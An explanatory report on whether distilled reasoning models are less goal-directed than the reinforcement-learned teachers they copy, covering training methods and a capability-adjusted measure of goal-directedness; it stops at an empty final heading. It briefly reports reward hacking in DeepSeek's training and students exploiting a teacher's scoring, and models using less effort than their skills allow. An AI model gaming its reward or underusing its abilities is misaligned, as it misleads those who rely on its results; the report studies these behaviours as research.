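# Are distilled reasoning models less goal-directed than the reinforcement-learned models they copy?

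## How are reinforcement-learned reasoning models and their distilled students made?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering. Developers make such models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In distillation, a developer takes the written reasoning of an existing model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce it. The standard example of both methods is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with six smaller students. A student is not rewarded for finding answers itself, which raises the question of whether it is less goal-directed than its teacher.

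### Pretraining, imitation and reward

Both kinds of model begin with pretraining. A developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to each token given the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that objective and changes the text. The developer collects questions *q* with good outputs *o* and trains the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss on each output:

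L = −[log p(o₁ | q) + log p(o₂ | q, o₁) + log p(o₃ | q, o₁, o₂) + …]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the next token in the example. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training corrects the model most strongly where the example differs most from what the model would have written. DeepSeek's distillation uses this procedure, except that another model wrote most of the examples. Each record of reasoning and an answer is called a trace.

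Outcome-based RL requires questions and a way to check answers, but no example outputs. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference; for code, it runs tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it does not depend on how the model reached the answer.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second network to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question.

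Suppose the model answers one question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage of a right answer is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and that of a wrong one is (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of the two right answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the update small, the algorithm clips the gain from changing an answer's probability too far at once and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then answers new questions, and the process repeats.

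The model learns from a problem's reward only when its group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between its right and wrong answers. With *k* right answers out of *G*, that standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G, which peaks at an even split and is zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong. A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will get all eight answers in a group wrong about two times in three, and the reward then contributes nothing. On a large set of mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups in which the reward contributes nothing at 44% for groups of eight.

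### What each signal carries

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula. Both adjust the log-probability of each token in an output, and a coefficient scales the adjustment. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the outputs come from a fixed collection. In GRPO the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative, and the outputs come from the model being trained.

Imitation provides much more information per token than a right-or-wrong reward. A trace of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 targets, whereas the reward supplies at most one bit for the whole attempt. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that all tokens in a response share the outcome, which doesn't show how useful any single decision was. For example, a pointless digression in a correct answer gets the same credit as the key idea.

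However, *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the token count can greatly overstate the reusable training signal, because many positions in a text push the parameters in nearly the same direction, while others push in directions specific to that text. The paper analyzes a newer form of distillation, but the caution probably applies to plain SFT too. SFT also trains the student on the whole trace with equal weight. According to *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026), a correct trace guarantees a correct result but not good reasoning, and it may contain redundant derivations or mistakes that the model later repaired.

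Imitation gives the student no information about its own attempts. The student sees no answers marked wrong, and the loss does not depend on whether it could reach the answer unaided. RL provides this information, but only on problems the model already solves occasionally. A trace can show the student a solution it would never have found, which may be part of why small models gain so much from distillation. In early experiments, DeepSeek ran RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter model and saw no meaningful gain on its main mathematics test, which it attributes to the models' limited capacity.

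### From R1-Zero to R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and its supplements describe DeepSeek's training, which began with R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It used no worked examples and rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. During training, the score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to above 70%, and responses lengthened from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. DeepSeek had not prescribed rechecking or backtracking, which presumably spread because they led to more correct answers.

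R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used a longer training process for R1, with three intermediate checkpoints called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The last column of the table below gives the percentage of hard problems each model solved on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

| Model | Starts from | Training | Hard problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
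| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL only | 17.1 |
| Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on a few thousand "cold-start" traces | 23.2 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | First RL stage, on reasoning problems | 30.4 |
| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 33.2 |
| R1 | Dev3 | Second RL stage, on reasoning and general requests | 34.4 |

The cold-start traces began as R1-Zero outputs. DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable, and human annotators and another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them in a conversational first person. DeepSeek chose this style because users like it, and warns that its vividness mainly reflects the company's own engineering. A trace may therefore sound determined because of this styling. The first RL stage then used R1-Zero's method with an added reward for staying in one language.

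DeepSeek then used Dev2 to write traces and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on them, along with other data, instead of training Dev2 further. Whatever the first RL stage had instilled could therefore reach the resulting model, Dev3, only through text. This makes Dev3 largely a distilled model, with the same base as its teacher. It performed about as well as Dev2 on LiveCodeBench, scoring slightly higher on the hard problems and nearly the same on the medium ones (81.4% against 81.8%). Any comparison of R1 with its students has to account for the fact that R1 is Dev3 plus one more round of RL. In that last round, rule-based checks still scored the reasoning problems, while learned reward models scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses to general requests.

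### The 800,000 samples and the six students

The distilled students copied reasoning traces from Dev2, the checkpoint at the end of the first RL stage, according to the supplement on data preparation in *DeepSeek-R1*. The finished R1 could not have written these traces, because the same curated set was used in R1's own second SFT stage. The traces are usually attributed to R1, and another supplement, which is less exact, describes 800,000 samples "generated with DeepSeek-R1".

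DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. It checked some responses with fixed rules and others by having DeepSeek-V3 compare them with a reference answer. It also discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. About 200,000 more samples came from the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline and covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself ("self-cognition"). DeepSeek-V3 also supplied the reasoning for some of these.

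The exact total is 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens. Of these, 395,285 are mathematics, 211,129 are code, about 10,000 each are science and logic, and 177,812 are everything else. Nearly all consist of one question and one response, so the students were trained on plenty of long reasoning but hardly any examples of tasks carried out over many turns.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on this set for two to three epochs (passes through the data):

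| Model | Base model | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 57.5 |
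| R1 (for comparison) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Llama models come from Meta. Two of the Qwen models had extra mathematical training, and the largest Llama was a chat model already tuned to follow instructions, so "base model" here means only the model DeepSeek started from.

DeepSeek did not train any of the six students with RL, because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone. It expected RL to improve them substantially and left that work to other researchers. The students also skipped R1's final training stage, which included safety training. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that R1 was trained against a safety reward model built from 106,000 labelled prompts, and that no comparable training is documented for the students.

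Some later students trained on their own attempts, as RL models do. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B, which skipped RL but combined ordinary distillation with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher grades it token by token. Unlike the reward in RL, the teacher's feedback is not grounded in whether the answer was correct, as *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) observes.

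### Less goal-directed, or only less capable?

This report compares teachers and students on four properties. Goal-directedness is how fully a model uses its capabilities to pursue its assigned goal. Persistence is continuing to pursue a goal despite setbacks, distractions, the length of the task or pressure to switch goals. Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting the way a task is checked instead of doing the task. DeepSeek saw this in its own training, when the score from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether it is being tested.

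A student could differ from R1 on any of these for reasons unrelated to imitation. It is smaller, comes from a different base and, as the table shows, solves fewer problems. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that open reasoning models now mix SFT and RL in so many ways that two checkpoints may differ at once in training signal, reasoning style and computing budget. The RL-trained model is not always the more capable one. When DeepSeek applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the result scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the student made from the same base scored 72.6%.

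If R1 finishes a long task and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stops halfway, the student may have abandoned the goal, or it may have been unable to do the next step. Only the first would make it less goal-directed. We therefore need to test whether, when two models are equally able to do every part of a task, the one that learned by imitation uses less of that ability to pursue the goal.

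## Why might a student be less goal-directed than its teacher, and why might it not be?

A student might be less goal-directed than its teacher because RL rewards correct answers, whereas SFT rewards matching the teacher's tokens, whether or not they helped. The student could therefore learn to produce text that looks like purposeful reasoning without learning to steer towards the answer. On the other hand, if the student writes what the teacher would write, it also does what the teacher would do, so there is no further tendency it could be missing. Both arguments are sound as far as they go. The dispute is over how closely the student copies the teacher and what happens in situations that the training data did not cover.

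### Imitation without consequences

SFT never changes token 100 of a trace based on whether a different token would have made the rest go better. RL can, because it also reinforces early decisions whose benefit appears only thousands of tokens later. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), a paper on newer distillation methods, describes the student's lack of reward for its own actions as the major drawback of ordinary distillation.

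The argument is stronger if pretraining produces a predictor, or simulator, of text. Such a system can continue a passage by a determined detective or a bored clerk, and it doesn't need to share a writer's goal to predict what the writer would do next. A current version of this view is the *persona selection model* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic is less sure whether later training also adds goals beyond producing plausible text, and its full statement of the view leaves open whether some agency lies outside the Assistant character.

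The predictor view also applies to teachers. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of AI alignment, attributes the competence of today's language models largely to imitative learning. If that is right, R1 is also mostly an imitator, with some RL added, and the gap in goal-directedness between it and its students may be small for that reason alone.

It is also hard to draw conclusions about behavior from the predictor view. Suppose a model predicts a strong chess player's moves perfectly, and someone plays the predicted moves on a real board. The moves will answer threats, exploit mistakes and win games. The play is equally goal-directed, in the sense used here, whether or not the model has any stake in winning. The predictor view yields a testable claim only if the model's play sometimes differs from the player's, presumably in positions unlike those it learned from.

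*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come from positions a novice rarely reaches. A student that makes an early mistake must continue from text the teacher would not have written, where further mistakes are more likely. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites the classical result that if a learner errs at a small rate ε on the expert's own states, the gap between its performance and the expert's over T steps can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to εT².

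On a 1,000-step task, a student that slips once in 10,000 steps loses about 50 steps on average if a slip spoils every later step, but only 0.1 if it recovers at once. A student that doesn't recover starts well and then wanders, which looks much like weak goal-directedness. Training on reasoning traces probably reduces the problem, because the traces include mistakes that the teacher noticed and corrected. However, the student practices recovering only from the kinds of mistakes the teacher makes.

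### What a perfect copy would inherit

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) state in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* that the distillation loss reaches its minimum only when the student's next-token probabilities equal the teacher's, provided the training text covers everything the teacher might write. On prompts from the same distribution, such a student would give up as often as its teacher, persist as long, and exploit a faulty check at the same rate, even though it was never rewarded for success. Any difference on familiar tasks must therefore come from an imperfect fit or from how the developer selected the traces.

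A student much smaller than its teacher will almost certainly fit it imperfectly. SFT minimizes the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which measures how badly the student's probabilities cover what the teacher writes. In Song and Zheng's example, the teacher's distribution has two peaks and the student's can have only one. The best forward fit stretches over both peaks and puts more probability between them than the teacher does. By analogy, a small student might blend two solution strategies that R1 keeps separate, starting one and drifting into the other. That would look like a lack of purpose, but it would be caused by the student's limited capacity, so a larger student should show less of it.

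A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. Song and Zheng describe scaling experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which, at a fixed student size and training budget, the student improved with better teachers up to a point, then got worse. Those experiments used pretraining text, so they are only weak evidence about R1's students.

Filtering the teacher's traces could make a student more or less persistent than its teacher. DeepSeek discarded traces with wrong answers, which would include any in which the teacher gave up and any in which it kept working but still failed. Its students therefore had no examples of how the teacher handles a problem it can't solve, which is where persistence matters most.

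The perfect-copy argument does not guarantee that a student will match its teacher outside the training distribution. Many different networks fit the same data, so two models can agree on every prompt of the kind they trained on and diverge elsewhere. DeepSeek's students trained almost entirely on single exchanges, so a task with tools and dozens of turns is new to them. On such a task, R1 extrapolates from DeepSeek-V3-Base and its RL, while a student extrapolates from Qwen or Llama. This difference is a reason to expect the two to behave differently, but not to expect the student to be less goal-directed.

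### Filtered imitation as weak reinforcement learning

Keeping only correct traces also makes imitation more like RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method in which a model samples several responses to each question and then trains on them, weighting each by a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's distillation applied the same weights to another model's responses.

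Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection exact, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivation step by step. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to a trace y, let μ(y) be the probability under the model that wrote the data, and let R be 1 for a correct trace and 0 otherwise. RL maximizes J, the average reward when π writes the traces. Since the traces came from μ, the average needs a correction for how much more or less likely π is to write each one:

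J = average over μ of [π(y)/μ(y)] · R(y)

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Putting π(y)/μ(y) in place of u gives:

J ≥ average over μ of R(y) · log π(y), plus a constant

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the objective of SFT on correct traces, so fine-tuning on them raises a lower bound on the RL objective.

The floor is close to J only while the model stays near μ, the source of its data. If training makes a correct trace three times as likely as under μ, that trace's term is 3 in J and 2.1 in the floor. At ten times as likely, the terms are 10 and 3.3. The logarithm also heavily penalizes making any correct trace in the data improbable, so SFT pushes the student to reproduce all the teacher's correct traces, including wasteful ones. RL doesn't require this, since a model that always gives the same right answer gets full reward. Qin and Springenberg modified SFT by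 reweighting the examples to bring the floor closer to J, and reached 66.7% on AIME 2024.

The methods still differ in whose attempts get the reward, how often new attempts replace old ones, and whether failures count against the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that training without negative examples keeps a model close to its data source, which limits progress until someone samples new data. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers and argues that this approximates a policy-gradient update, the basic step of RL. A developer could turn distillation into RL gradually by letting the student write the traces, resampling them after each round, and then adding a penalty for failures. DeepSeek's students are at the imitation end of that range, because another model wrote their traces and the reward only selected among that model's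 attempts.

This makes it harder to believe that RL creates a goal and SFT only a resemblance to one, because no step along the way is obviously where the change happens. RL still often works better in practice, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) offers an explanation based on how much data each method needs, without involving goals. When checking an answer is easier than producing one, learning the checker takes little data, and RL then has to search only among models that do well by that simple checker.

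### What the student of a reinforcement-learned model copies

RL usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as GRPO does. The developer maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where a larger β means a stronger pull back. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy (the model viewed as a rule for choosing what to write) is then:

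π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for agents that act over many steps.

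Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, writing correct solution A with probability 0.15 and correct solution B with probability 0.05. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct solution by e², or about 7.4. This raises the success rate to 65%, and β = 0.2 raises it to 97%. In both cases A remains three times as likely as B, because both earned the same reward.

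If a developer distills this ideal RL-trained model using only its correct traces, the student's target is 75% A and 25% B. Filtering the reference model's traces in the same way would give the same target, whatever the value of β. In this ideal case, the student learns to imitate the reference model's correct traces, and the teacher's RL only increases the share of traces that are usable.

Actual RL departs from the ideal. Korbak and colleagues note that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward outputs, even if the reward is perfect, and variety can collapse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which analyzes language models as predictors, adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives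 a version of the formula in which each round's policy depends on the previous round's as well as on the reference, and proves that the success rate settles above the reference model's. R1-Zero's responses also became much longer during RL, which is hard to achieve just by reselecting among answers the base model already gave. A network uses the same parameters for all problems, so learning from one problem changes how it writes correct answers to others. A student can pick up these changes from the traces.

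Chen, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a student learns from its teacher's solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on R1's solutions to logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, then ran GRPO until the model solved over 80% of its test puzzles. They sampled solutions to about 1,000 puzzles from this RL-trained model and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on them. The copy matched the RL-trained model without any RL of its own. Fine-tuning on R1's solutions to the same questions worked much worse. On a mathematics test, fine-tuning on about 700 R1 traces lowered the base model's score from 23.8% to 18.4%.

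When teacher and student share a base model, training the student on the teacher's text alone can transfer all the accuracy that RL added. This supports the view that a student is no less goal-directed than its teacher, although Chen and colleagues did not measure persistence or any other aspect of goal pursuit. The result also suggests that a small student struggles with R1's traces partly because they come from such a different model, which would make DeepSeek's students a poor test of imitation in general.

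### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation lets the student act while keeping the teacher as the standard. Thinking Machines Lab describes the procedure. The student writes a response. The teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. Each token then gets an advantage:

advantage = log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability)

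If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. The rest is ordinary RL code, and the student then writes new responses.

*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) shows that the procedure is exactly KL-regularized RL. The reward for a token is log (teacher's probability) − log (reference model's probability), and the reward and the KL penalty are weighted equally (β = 1). When this reward is substituted into Korbak's formula, the reference model cancels out and the optimum is the teacher.

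A developer can also give the reward more weight than the penalty. As *D^2-OPD* (2026) describes, a weight of 1 recovers the teacher, and a larger weight extrapolates beyond it, continuing in the direction from the reference to the teacher. For example, if the reference gives a token probability 0.2, the teacher gives it 0.4, and there is only one alternative token, a weight of 2 makes the student's target 0.64. If the reference is the teacher as it was before RL, the student learns an exaggerated version of whatever RL changed. A distilled model could then be more goal-directed than its teacher. According to Song and Zheng, such extrapolation can help in mathematics and code, but too much of it goes with worse performance and longer responses.

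On-policy distillation therefore removes one of two complaints about imitation, that the student never practices in situations of its own making. The other remains, because the reward still measures agreement with the teacher, usually one token at a time. Thinking Machines Lab scores each token without counting its effect on later ones, because it found no benefit from counting it. In one of its examples, a student gets a question about ice cubes in a frying pan wrong by treating it as pure arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalize the phrases that led to the mistake. They don't penalize the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the text before it, whereas an RL reward would have depended only on that answer.

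This token-by-token credit can fail in theory. Song and Zheng report two examples constructed by Agrawal and colleagues. In one, a step towards a teacher with a higher average reward lowers the student's own reward. In the other, an early decision that matters only later gets no credit. These examples prove only that such failures can happen, and the method does well in practice. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the developers of Qwen3, from the same starting point, reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 with RL and 74.4% with on-policy distillation, using a tenth of the computing time for distillation.

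Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, provide a closer comparison. Their teacher, JustRL-1.5B, came from RL on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and their student was that same distilled model. On three years of AIME problems, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, against 39.3% for the teacher, and its average response length came close to the teacher's. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained student could solve everything the trained one could, so training had not taught it to solve new problems. It had made right answers the student already produced occasionally much more frequent, as the KL-regularized formula also predicts for RL.

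### Students that fit an imperfect teacher too well

If the teacher serves as a reward, a student might exploit the teacher's flaws. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. The student keeps getting closer to the teacher while moving away from what the teacher was supposed to represent. Detecting this requires a known truth, so they used one language model, the oracle, as that truth. They trained a teacher on the oracle's responses and a student on the teacher's, using models from Google's small T5 family on tasks such as summarization, and tracked the student's distance from both.

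When the student trained for up to 50 epochs on a fixed set of responses, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. This rise disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new responses throughout training, and it was worse when the same number of responses covered fewer prompts. With only one to three epochs, the distance from the oracle stayed stable. DeepSeek's students trained for about as few epochs on a large and varied set, so this kind of teacher hacking probably explains little about them. A student that hacks its teacher in this sense also doesn't necessarily cheat on tasks.

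Training on its own new responses does not always protect the student. Thinking Machines Lab calls its reward "unhackable", in the sense that a high score always means behavior the teacher finds probable. Cui and colleagues found that this was not enough when Qwen3-4B was the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base was the student. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses ran into the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit in 2.1% of its own responses and was never severely repetitive. But it gave its highest scores to long, repetitive text when the student wrote it, perhaps because repetition is easy to predict once it has begun. Leaving responses that reached the limit out of training raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already gone through SFT avoided the collapse and gave an average accuracy of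 16.4%.

A student can therefore pursue its training reward very effectively and still end up worse at the task than its teacher, with habits the teacher doesn't have. Its failure to finish a problem would come from optimizing the wrong objective rather than from the passivity that the argument from imitation predicts.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses below can all be partly true at once. Each prediction is about the gap in goal-directedness we would see between an RL-trained teacher and its student.

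| Hypothesis | Tasks like the training data | Unfamiliar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student learned the form of goal pursuit without the steering | Little or no gap | A gap even at equal capability, as the student keeps to the teacher's style after it stops helping |
| The student copied the goal pursuit along with the text | No gap | No consistent gap once base model and capability match |
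| The student fits the teacher imperfectly | A gap that shrinks with a larger student or more data | A larger gap, in line with the loss of capability |
| Errors compound after the student's first slip | No gap on short tasks, and a growing one on long tasks | The same pattern but steeper; on-policy distillation narrows it |
| Filtering removed the teacher's failures | Little gap on problems both can solve | A gap in either direction on problems neither can solve, which changes if the developer keeps failed traces |
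| The student over-optimizes an imperfect teacher | A gap that appears late in training, with habits the teacher lacks | The same habits, probably stronger where the teacher's scores are less reliable |

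## How can goal-directedness be measured apart from capability?

The most direct way to measure goal-directedness apart from capability is to compare a model's result with the best result its own skills would allow. Some researchers instead measure how well a goal predicts a model's behavior, and others look inside the network for a plan.

### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, express this comparison as a formula:

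GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average return, meaning the total reward it earns on the task. R₀ is the average return from acting at random. R_c, the ceiling, is the best average return possible with the model's level of the relevant skills. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its skills, even if they are weak, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers set the ceiling too low.

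Nobody can observe the ceiling directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it. They choose tasks that break into subtasks, test the model on each subtask alone, and simulate how well it would do on the full task if it handled each subtask as well as it did in the separate tests.

The tests use a text-based world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can ask for a block's height as often as it likes, but each reading contains random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. In the Information Gathering task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is off by about 0.3 cm, so measuring each block repeatedly helps the model pick the two tallest.

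In the matching subtask, Height Estimation, the model only has to report the height of one block. The researchers record its errors and then run this simulation:

1. Take the true block heights and the model's return from one of its Information Gathering runs.
2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors and add it to the true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest. Their true combined height is one sample of the ceiling.
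4. Pick two blocks at random. Their combined height is one sample of the random return.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and average.

For example, suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.2 and 7.6 cm tall and the errors drawn are −0.3, −0.5 and +0.4. The estimates are then 8.7, 7.7 and 8.0, so the simulation stacks the first and third blocks and gets 16.6 cm, when 17.2 cm was possible. The ceiling therefore allows for the mistakes the model makes when it only has to measure.

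The scale covers a narrow range of heights. If block heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm, two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm. The tallest two average 16.25 cm combined when there are three blocks and 17.5 cm when there are five. For a model that measures perfectly, an average shortfall of 0.25 cm lowers the score by 0.2 points with three blocks and 0.1 with five.

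### What the block tasks showed

Everitt and colleagues used four main tasks:

| Task | What the model must do | Skills that set the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them and selecting the best |
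| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of distracting text | The same three skills, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All five skills |

They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds per setting.

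Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores were too uncertain to rule out full goal-directedness. All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking them.

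The goal-directedness scores depended on more than task performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness on it because they built towers about as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built nearly perfectly in isolation but did no better than the others at the whole task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this mostly held on separate tests of rebuilding a fallen tower and taking repeated measurements. That consistency is some evidence that the score reflects a property of the model rather than a quirk of one task.

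A long conversation might also make a model perform worse, however goal-directed it is. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation at least as long as the full task would require. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length alone didn't explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

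Encouragement had a moderate effect. The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. On Information Gathering, the first prompt improved its performance and the second worsened it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below its ceiling. Encouragement doesn't teach a model to measure blocks, so the improvement suggests that the model had ability it wasn't using. A comparison of R1 with a student should use the same set of prompts for both models, since one may respond to encouragement more than the other.

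Asking models how motivated they are would be easier, but self-reports are a poor way to compare a teacher with its student. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) did find that models reporting higher motivation for a task also tended to put in more effort and perform better, but SFT can train a student to describe its motivation in the teacher's words whether or not it tries as hard as the teacher.

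### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A teacher and its student attempt the same task, on which random actions earn 10.

| | Random return | Ceiling | Actual return | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 10 | 18 | 16 | 6 / 8 = 0.75 |
| Student | 10 | 14 | 13 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |

The teacher's return is twice as far above chance as the student's, but by this measure they are equally goal-directed, because each achieves three quarters of what its skills allow. A benchmark that reported only returns would make the student look much less goal-directed.

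The comparison depends heavily on the estimated ceilings. If both are really 1 point higher than estimated, the teacher's score falls to 0.67 and the student's to 0.60. If both are 1 point lower, the teacher scores 0.86 and the student 1.00. A 1-point error can therefore make either model look more goal-directed, depending on its direction. A small error *e* in the ceiling changes the score by about GD × *e* / (R_c − R₀), so at equal scores it changes the student's score twice as much, because the student's ceiling is half as far above chance.

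The errors may also differ between the two models. The method assumes that a short subtask brings out more of a model's ability than a long task does. If a student measures each block only once even when the subtask is just to measure, its ceiling will be too low and it will look fully goal-directed. An unfamiliar format could have the opposite effect. Tasks with dozens of turns are new to R1's students, so the format may lower their actual return more than their subtask results. Their scores would then fall even if they used their abilities as fully as R1 does.

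The score is almost uninformative when a student's ceiling is close to the random return. For example, if the random return is 10, the ceiling is 10.5 and the student's return is 10.3, the score is 0.6, but an uncertainty of 0.3 in the student's return gives a range from 0 to 1.2. If the ceiling equals the random return, the score is undefined. Researchers would do better to set a minimum gap between the ceiling and the random return before the experiment, drop tasks on which the student's gap is smaller, and publish the returns alongside the scores.

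The score also depends on how unfinished runs are treated. Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model had not completed the task after a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, which happened occasionally with the smaller models. Suppose the invented student finishes 20 of 30 runs with an average return of 13 and wanders aimlessly in the other 10. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives a score of 0.75. Counting each of them as a random return of 10 lowers the average return to 12 and the score to 0.5. A comparison with R1 should count such runs, because wandering is one of the behaviors in question.

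### Applying the test to reasoning models

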